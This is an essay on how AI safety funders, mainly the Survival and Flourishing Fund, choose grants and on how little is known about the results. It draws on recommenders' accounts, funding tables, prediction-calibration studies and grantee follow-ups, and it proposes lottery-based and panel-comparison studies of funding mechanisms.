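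SFC admitted that its software isn't always free of bugs, and promised to collect feedback and interview recommenders after the round ended. It did not respond to the estimate of lost value, the choice of recommenders or the complaint about other funders' money. Its corrections make the round look less chaotic than the post did, but they don't address the post's main argument about grant quality.

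Stein-Perlman made one of the larger complaints, that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) confirms in its FAQ that it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant. It gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, so a rejected group has to guess what went wrong and may then face a different panel that doesn't know the first one's reasons.

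The recommender who endorsed the post did not reveal what concerned them most, but wrote that SFF had suggested waiting to discuss it until SFF settled a policy in September. Stein-Perlman criticised new eligibility rules, some of which were meant to keep SFF from funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. He thought the rules wasted evaluation time and left people unsure who could apply.

He also predicted that if SFF surveyed the other five Main Track recommenders, at least three would report a negative experience overall, though most would be less pessimistic than he was. SFC's promised interviews could test this prediction. Three of the twelve recommenders have publicly supported the specific criticisms, but people with complaints are more likely to write about a process than people who found it tolerable. Mowshowitz had read the post before giving his account, so his agreement is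 not fully independent.

One commenter thought a private note would have done less damage to SFF's reputation. Another thought the post reflected well on SFF, because they had never seen a grantmaker at a foundation publicly explain why the foundation was doing a poor job. Habryka has argued that a foundation's staff share a reputation, which encourages them to appear united in front of their funder. SFF's recommenders compete for influence and mostly leave after the round, so they have less reason to protect one another.

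It can be hard to tell whether a complaint about the software matters, as with matching pledges. Stein-Perlman doubted that recommenders understood their own settings for pledges, and also thought applicants couldn't predict what opting in would do. In 2025 applicants chose their own matching rates, and 22 of the 29 with pledges chose one to one. Four chose the lowest rate, 0.25. One of them, FAR AI, had to raise about $2.9 million from others to collect its full $719,000. Because the software counts the outside donations, a low rate presumably makes a pledge look more attractive. A group that expects to raise $2.9 million anyway loses nothing by choosing a low rate, and a recommender who didn't understand the setting could have rewarded such a group without meaning to.

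### Thirty hours, two hundred applications

SFF recommenders nominally have 30 hours, an average of nine minutes for each of 200 applications, but they don't divide their time evenly. According to Stein-Perlman, SFF asked them to spend one hour glancing at the top of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4. That is 18 to 24 seconds per application. They then had to enter evaluations for at least 50. Without meetings, the remaining 29 hours would allow about 35 minutes per application if they evaluated 50. If meetings took 12 hours in total, which is plausible given the long ones in 2021, that would fall to about 20 minutes.

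SFC replied that the required work was the same as in 2025 except for about 80 more proposals to skim. Skimming these would take less than half an hour at 20 seconds each and four hours at three minutes each, and even three minutes is hardly enough to understand an unfamiliar project. Even if the workload hadn't changed, it could have exceeded 30 hours in both years. Mowshowitz reports that he has consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long.

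Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman both blame the required steps as well as the number of applications. Mowshowitz complains of having to interact with every application several times, to little effect, and to do many things in small chunks of time. SFF has added a preliminary round of evaluation since 2021. Stein-Perlman thought he could have made good recommendations in 30 hours if he had been free to choose how to spend them. But recommenders have a reason to exceed the official hours, because those who spend more time tend to direct more money. Mowshowitz points out that a recommender may be allocating sums comparable to their lifetime earnings, and asks how long anyone would spend on that.

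Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, reported more than twice as many applications as in 2021, of consistently higher quality. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reported even more good applications the following year, with many of the groups outgrowing what the round could support. The number of proposals rose again in 2026, but there were still only twelve recommenders. Even with extensive notes, Mowshowitz found it impossible to keep that many applications in his head, and thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

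The panel as a whole evaluates more applications than any one member. Twelve recommenders who each evaluate 50 applications produce 600 evaluations, an average of three per application. These evaluations are spread unevenly, because recommenders choose what to study and many will choose the same well-known groups. Habryka recalls that in earlier rounds every application was also assigned to at least one recommender for investigation, which would have ensured that someone read the obscure ones.

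SFF's recommenders supported 88 of about 120 proposals (73 percent) in 2025 and 114 of about 200 (57 percent) in 2026. These rates aren't comparable to the 6 percent of 654 applications that Astral Codex Ten funded in 2025, because SFF's speculators turn applicants away before the recommenders start. Since recommenders support most of the proposals they see, much of their work is probably deciding how much each group should get. That depends on how quickly additional money becomes less useful to a group, which is hard to judge in 20 minutes.

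### What the published tables show about agreement

SFF's tables for 2024 and 2025 list how much each track gave to each project. A row-by-row count shows roughly how often the tracks supported the same projects.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects listed | 80 | 88 |
| Supported by one track | 54 | 33 |
| Supported by two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| Supported by all three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Supported only by the synthetic mean recommender | 3 | 0 |
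| At least $50,000 from each of two tracks | 6 | 25 |
| Share of money going to projects that one track supported | 52% | 16% |
| Share of money going to the ten largest recommendations | 41% | 38% |
| Median recommendation | $144,000 | $240,000 |

In 2024 most projects received money from only one track. In 2025 most received money from at least two, though often in very unequal amounts. For 30 of the 55 projects that more than one track funded that year, at most one track gave $50,000 or more.

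Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the tracks disagreed, because they had different briefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked the Main Track to serve fairness, freedom and many other values, while the other two tracks concentrated on one theme each. In 2024, 93 percent of the Fairness Track's money went to projects that neither of the other tracks supported, such as university research groups. SFF may have wanted this. A track may also give a project nothing because another track has already covered the project's needs.

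The rise in overlap doesn't prove that the recommenders' views converged, either, because both tracks supported more projects in 2025. The Freedom Track directed more than four times as much money, so it could go much further down its list. It supported 71 projects, up from 43, while the Main Track supported 60, up from 46. If the two had chosen that many projects independently from the 120 proposals, they would have had about 36 in common. They had 46, which is more than chance would predict but by a fairly modest margin, and some of the agreement may have come from the two groups talking to each other.

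Money looks similarly concentrated in both years. The smaller half of the recommendations received about 15 percent of the total each time, although the round nearly doubled in size. Organizations could receive large sums without wide support. In 2025 MIRI, PIBBSS, Lightcone Infrastructure and SecureDNA, all among the ten largest, each got about 95 percent or more of their money from a single track. The money was also concentrated by subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of the $34.33 million as AI funding and about $2.5 million as biosecurity. The rest went to causes as varied as fertility and forecasting.

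The tables also support Stein-Perlman's complaint that applicants can't predict what they will get. Thirty-four groups appear in both years. Eight received smaller recommendations in 2025, even though the total grew by 81 percent, and the amounts for fifteen changed by a factor of three or more. The Center for AI Safety's recommendation fell from $1.146 million to $289,000, while the AI Policy Institute's rose from $142,000 to $1.635 million. Some of these groups must have had very different needs in the second year, or other funders, and some of the larger amounts were conditional on matching. But the panel also changed. Only three recommenders are named in both years, and none of them was on the Main Track.

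Nine projects listed in the 2024 table had no speculation grant, and eight of them got all their track funding from the Fairness Track. That track's recommenders seem to have wanted projects that the speculators, whom Tallinn and SFF's advisers choose, either did not know or did not value. Most of those projects would have received nothing if a speculation grant had been strictly required.

### How long applicants wait

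For the 2026 Main Round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April, planned to announce results in September and expected to pay the grants by the end of the year. Stein-Perlman objects that facts and plans change in five months, and that many projects can't start or expand until they have at least a year's funding.

| | Time to a decision | What applicants submit |
|---|---|---|
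| SFF Main Round | About five months after the deadline | One long form |
| SFF speculation grant | Usually a few weeks to a month | The same form |
| Lightcone Commons | Planned as two months after the deadline; 10 to 14 weeks in the first round | Answers to four questions |
| Astralis Foundation's call for proposals | Eight weeks at most, according to its plan | A first application that takes under an hour |

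The last row comes from Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It covers one subject and gives a promise rather than a record of what happened. That difference matters because the first round of Lightcone Commons missed its own target. Manifund and Coefficient Giving are harder to place because Manifund's published data doesn't show how long applicants waited, and Coefficient Giving's simpler approvals should save time, but applicants can't tell from them how many weeks to expect.

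The frequency of rounds affects how long applicants wait more than the time spent evaluating does. If project ideas arise evenly throughout the year, an applicant to an annual round waits eleven months on average, six for the deadline and five for the decision. With quarterly rounds and a two-month evaluation, the average wait is three and a half months. Even if every quarterly round took as long as Lightcone's first, the average wait would be under five months.

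SFC responds that speculation grants exist to provide money quickly. The $8 million approved in April and May equals about 13 percent of what the Main Round later recommended, a substantial sum for urgent needs. But most speculation grants are small compared with what a group eventually receives, so a group that wants to hire three people still has to wait. Even after approving a speculation grant, SFF typically takes about 20 business days to pay a charity, and checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months.

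### Effort and overhead

SFC defends its long application form on the grounds that it filters out weak proposals. Suppose the form takes 20 hours and an applicant's time is worth $100 an hour, so applying costs $2,000. Someone with a careless proposal and a 1 percent chance of winning $100,000 would not apply, because their expected gain is only $1,000, while a serious applicant with a 40 percent chance would. But the form would also deter serious applicants with small projects, since a 40 percent chance of winning $4,000 is worth only $1,600. It also favours organisations that employ professional grant writers.

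Applicants disagree about how burdensome SFF's form is. Stein-Perlman considers it exceptionally long and thinks it keeps promising projects away. A commenter used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found it much easier, though it had many near-duplicate questions. Lightcone Commons says on its application page that applying takes "a few minutes". That is probably enough time to fill in the form, but anyone asking for $500,000 would do well to spend longer on the answers.

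The costs of running the systems are only partly public. At the full rates, Lightcone Commons' 5 percent charge, which includes the evaluators' pay, would come to $2.25 million on a $45 million round. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* advertised a job for an engineer to maintain and improve the evaluation software, at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. That salary would have been 1.3 to 1.8 percent of the money SFF distributed that year. SFC has other costs, so its total overhead must be higher, but nothing suggests that it exceeds Lightcone's.

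SFF uses very little expert time for the money it moves. Twelve recommenders working 30 hours each would have directed the $63.13 million of 2026 at about $175,000 an hour, or $58,000 if they really worked three times as long. Coefficient Giving's 75 or so AI safety staff, working about 1,800 hours a year each, would distribute its expected $1 billion at roughly $7,400 an hour. The comparison overstates the difference, because it leaves out SFF's speculators and SFC's staff, while Coefficient Giving's staff also look for projects and manage grants. Even so, SFF could double its recommenders' hours and still use very little expert time. At $200 an hour, another 30 hours from each of the twelve would cost $72,000, about 0.1 percent of the money. That would be well worth the money if Stein-Perlman is even roughly right about the value SFF is losing and the extra hours went into judging applications.

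### AI in the evaluations

SFF already relies on AI to cope with the volume of applications. Recommenders often worked from AI summaries, and Stein-Perlman would prefer that they read shorter applications instead. Mowshowitz was more positive. He thought the better tools, including AI tools, helped a lot, and that improvements SFC made during the round were already bringing large gains. SFC has said it used AI in roughly five to ten ways in 2026, one of which was suggesting improvements to recommenders' notes.

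Lightcone Commons gives evaluators more freedom to choose how they work, along with AI tools and a generous budget for running language models. This makes them less likely to all depend on the same software. If twelve people read the same summary and it omits a serious weakness, they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Evaluators who ask different models different questions are more likely to notice the weakness.

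AI also weakens SFC's argument for a long form. Applicants can now have a model write most of their answers, so completing a long form no longer shows much effort. The length may mainly deter applicants who choose to write their own answers.

The testimony about AI covers convenience and speed but doesn't show whether the grants improved. SFC could test this fairly easily by giving half the recommenders the full text of a random selection of applications and the other half only the summaries, then comparing the curves they draw before any discussion. If the two groups differed no more than recommenders usually do, SFF could rely on summaries with more confidence. If those who read the full text kept finding problems that the others missed, SFF would know which applications a person should read in full.

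## What is known about the results of the grants

Few people have checked what the grants achieved. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, rated 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made in November 2018 and April 2019, after every grantee had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, Sempere searched Google and two online forums, then judged whether the project had gone as well as expected.

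| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, but they made up only 41 percent of the money. If all six of the unknown projects also went well, that share would be 76 percent. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but contacted some and found that they had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. The table omits another five grants, worth $195,000, because Sempere saw a conflict of interest in rating them.

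Sempere published two of the assessments in full. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at between 7 and 30 cents per view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and was rated "as successful as expected", based largely on its founder's account.

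These ratings compare projects with expectations, so a modest project with a modest result counts as a success. One person made all the ratings and knew who had funded the projects. The sample is too small to judge a fund that relies on rare great successes. Even if one grant in ten were a great success, a sample of 23 grants would contain none about 9 percent of the time. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

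Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform much better than those who hadn't. A funder could wait until applicants have done such work before funding them, but then only people who can afford to work unpaid would get started.

Manifund's staff have also looked back at some of their regrantors' choices. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, offered "low-confidence hot takes" on three grants that went well. Two regrantors gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, which then grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. Two others gave $9,000 for a yearly survey of AI safety research. The survey was published, but it got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned version for policymakers never came out. Neel Nanda, one of the survey's two funders, thought less of the grant than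 Richardson did.

Timaeus later received $500,000 from SFF, and Richardson thinks it would probably have found that money without Manifund. If so, the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors let the group start several months earlier and gave it some financial security. Richardson picked these three grants as successes, so they illustrate regranting at its best but don't show how often it works that well.

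### Judging the fund instead of its grants

In 2023, Giving What We Can assessed how funds chose their grants, to decide which funds to recommend to donors. Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) describes seeing some private information on all of the grants made by the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview Philanthropy ran. For many of the grants, this was only what Longview had told donors. Townsend also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants and investigations. They came across only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they could hardly judge whether Longview was turning down the right projects.

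The researchers were impressed by what they read. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two independent experts, and the researchers looked for gaps in the reasoning and found none. But they didn't know the subject and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. For an older grant, they compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview normally checked its forecasts only when considering a renewal.

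Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in evaluating the Emerging Challenges Fund. It had proposed the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its publicity, though it stopped writing the publicity partway through the evaluation. Townsend also discloses that Giving What We Can and Longview were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended both Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the LTFF. It found that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process, but recorded too little of its reasoning and answered applicants too slowly. Townsend thought Longview's procedures needed less improvement, but did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. The researchers could not justify preferring either fund, so they split their own fund's money equally between the two.

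Many of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants also went to projects that another funder would have supported. In those cases, as with shared projects on Lightcone Commons, the donors' real contribution was whatever the other funder did with the money it saved.

These evaluations lost most of their use when both funds closed in 2026. Giving What We Can decided that it could not apply its verdict on the LTFF to that fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

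### How well grantmakers predict

Grantmakers can also test their own judgement by writing down what they expect and checking later. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could include predictions when they recommended a grant, such as a 70 percent chance that a group would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed these predictions across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to check and 743 had been judged true or false.

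The predictions were mostly well *calibrated*, meaning that things staff thought 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time. The exception was the eight predictions made with more than 90 percent confidence, of which only slightly more than half, probably five, came true. Eight is a small sample, but if such predictions were really right 95 percent of the time, five or fewer out of eight would come true less than 1 percent of the time. Staff made these predictions in the documents that argued for a grant, which may have tempted them to sound certain.

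Calibration alone is not worth much. Since about half of the predicted events happened, someone who answered "50 percent" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone. Forecasters also need *resolution*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25, and the staff scored 0.217. That score breaks down roughly as

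0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

where 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were, 0.037 is the staff's resolution and 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. A resolution of 0.037 is what someone would achieve by sorting the events into two equal piles, one in which 69 percent happened and one in which 31 percent did. That is useful, but a long way from knowing which grantees will deliver. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that better resolution would take much more time.

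The true accuracy may be lower. The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true, and could choose events that were easy to predict. Staff had not yet scored many predictions that were due, often because they scored them only when a grant came up for renewal.

Predicting milestones is also a different skill from predicting impact. A grantmaker may correctly predict that a group will hire three researchers but be wrong about whether their research matters. Some of the predictions were about opinions or decisions, such as whether a trusted expert would rate the work "very good" or whether Open Philanthropy itself would want to renew the grant. These predictions could also be accurate even if the money went to the wrong projects.

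*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a more recent exercise, covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026. It gives separate forecasts for no donation, a partial donation and the full amount, which donors can compare to estimate how much difference their money would make. Only one of the three will happen for each proposal, so nobody can check the other two forecasts or the estimated effect of the donation.

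The outcomes also have to be concrete enough to check. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the forecast is about members of parliament signing a public statement. The exercise leaves out proposals that don't suit this kind of outcome, such as the co-working space Mox. In FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, the outcome for Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, is that two organisations document their use of its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch says many organisations already use the tools privately, so Transluce could have a lot of influence without meeting the test.

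### What grantees report and grantmakers regret

Asking grantees what happened takes less work than investigating them. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants from two rounds, which cost about $3 million in total and were not limited to AI. Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, gives no response rate, but his entries allow a rough count. Three years after the first round, 13 of 40 grantees sent no update, and one more sent none because of a mix-up over the request. One year after the second round, 4 of 33 sent none. So at most 65 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second replied.

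Not all the grantees who sent no update had failed. Alexander counts one of them, the Good Science Project, among his most impressive grantees, and another now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. But he could find no trace of two others, both from the second round.

The replies are also hard to interpret. Alexander was most impressed by lobbying groups, especially Good Ancestors, which he credits with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. He thinks this alone goes a substantial way towards justifying the money spent on all the grants. But he adds that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better ones.

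Alexander also estimated the grants' financial value. Companies that began with his grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5 percent of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would add the equivalent of another $10 million. He treats this only as a sanity check. One company accounts for much of the value, the valuations are old, and the calculation assumes that the charities did as well as the companies, which a donor would want to verify.

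He also concluded that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy projects, which is discouraging for funders who hope to find overlooked talent. A major exception was Manifold, a prediction market that began with $20,000 from him. When he liked an idea but doubted that it would lead to anything, he says, he was nearly always right to doubt it. However, he was recalling those doubts after seeing the results, which is weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

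Grantmakers seldom describe particular grants as mistakes. Alexander does describe one that way, a grant to RaDVaC, a group developing open-source vaccines that mostly fizzled out after the Covid pandemic. He writes, "I should have been able to predict this before the original grant". Two other grantees returned the money because they couldn't carry out their projects or accept the grant.

An outsider going through the LTFF's database found the fund's best-known disappointment. *Review of past grants* examines a $100,000 grant, made in July 2022, for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. The grant's main evaluator replied that they "probably wouldn't make the grant today". Someone defending the fund conceded that the grant was "bad in-retrospect", but pointed out that most early-stage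 projects produce nothing and that money was unusually plentiful at the time.

The LTFF raised its standards at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer. Bergal (2023) calculated that the new standard would have excluded 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. The calculation uses ratings from before the projects began, so it doesn't measure whether those grants succeeded. But it shows how much a fund's choices depend on its budget, which makes it difficult to compare funds that operated in different years.

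All these regrets concern wasted money. Harm is harder to find because reviewers usually look for signs that a project produced something. If a grant led to influential research that also sped up dangerous AI, a review like Sempere's might well rate it "more successful than expected". The lack of documented harm is therefore weak evidence that the grants caused none.

### Why nobody has compared the mechanisms

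No published study shows whether the S-process produces better grants than regranting, a committee or a full-time staff. Comparing them would be difficult even with good data on results, because funders and applicants choose each other. If Manifund's grantees did better than SFF's, the cause might be the regrantors, the small size of the grants or the kind of people who apply to Manifund.

The effect of a mechanism is also hard to separate from that of the people who use it. SFF's record, like the LTFF's in Parikh's view, may mostly reflect particular people's judgement. Good recommenders might choose well under almost any rule, and the S-process might not stop poor ones from choosing badly.

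The funders also share applicants. With permission, EA Funds passed almost all of the LTFF's live applications to Lightcone Commons, and many organisations receive money from several sources. Suppose two funders support a project worth 100 units. If the project needed both grants, it would have failed without either one, so each funder can claim all 100. If either funder would have paid for everything, neither made a difference, so each can claim nothing. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined, gives each funder 50 in both cases. To calculate it, the evaluator must know what each funder would have done alone, which often nobody recorded.

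People don't agree on what counts as success either. In the discussion of the video game, two participants judged an earlier game about a dangerous AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. Neither had surveyed the players. One knew of nobody who had begun working on AI safety because of the game. The other knew several people who had picked up important ideas from it, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

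Almost nobody tracks what happens to rejected applicants. Without that information, if half of a fund's grantees are doing good work after two years, evaluators cannot tell whether the money helped or the fund was good at choosing people who would have done good work anyway.

### A test that funders could run

Funders could learn what their grants achieve by holding a partial lottery, as some science funders do, and following both the winners and the losers for two years. The lottery could cover projects that a funder would only narrowly accept or reject. The Long-Term Future Fund has published fictionalised examples of such projects, including a six-month stipend for independent research.

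The number of applicants needed depends on what the funder measures. If 40 percent of the losers were still working on AI safety two years later, compared with 60 percent of the winners, the funder would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If 30 percent of the losers found equivalent funding elsewhere, the measured difference would shrink and the funder would need roughly twice as many people. The result would apply directly only to borderline projects, not to the fund's favourites.

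Comparing mechanisms would require a different study design. Suppose two panels consider the same 200 applications, one using the S-process and the other averaging its members' ratings. The organisers randomly assign recommenders to the panels each round, so that neither mechanism always has the better people. Each panel picks 100 projects. If they agree on 60, each has 40 picks that the other rejected. The funder supports the 60 and a random half of the other 80, which keeps the total at 100. Outside experts later rate how the disputed projects turned out, without knowing which panel chose them.

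This would yield about 20 funded projects per round from each panel's separate picks. If 10 percent of one panel's picks and 20 percent of the other's became great successes, the funder would need about 200 picks from each to detect the difference reliably. That would take ten rounds, or two and a half years on Lightcone Commons' planned schedule, plus the time for results to appear. A funder unwilling to wait could measure a more common outcome, but champion funding exists mainly to find great successes.

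SFF could begin with a cheaper study of grants it has already made. Experts could rate what each of the 88 projects recommended in 2025 has achieved, without knowing which 31 had support from the synthetic mean recommender. Two experts spending three hours each on every project, at $100 an hour, would cost $52,800, or about 0.15 percent of that round. The comparison would be imperfect, because some of the other 57 projects may also have been popular and the experts might recognise some projects. But it would give some evidence of whether widely liked projects do better than those with a few enthusiastic backers.

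Much of the information for such studies may already exist. In the discussion of the video game, a representative of EA Funds said grantees sent progress reports every six months. One commenter on *Review of past grants* suggested spending 2 percent of the LTFF's grant money on an outside review, or about $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year. Another suggested automatically showing grantees their original applications, asking how they had done, and checking a random sample of the answers.

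Funders' scheduled reviews are less ambitious. Longview planned to publish a final report on the Emerging Challenges Fund in late 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, the first by the end of the year, and EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by these reports. Giving What We Can's evaluation in early 2027 will come too soon to show what most of the new fund's grants achieved.
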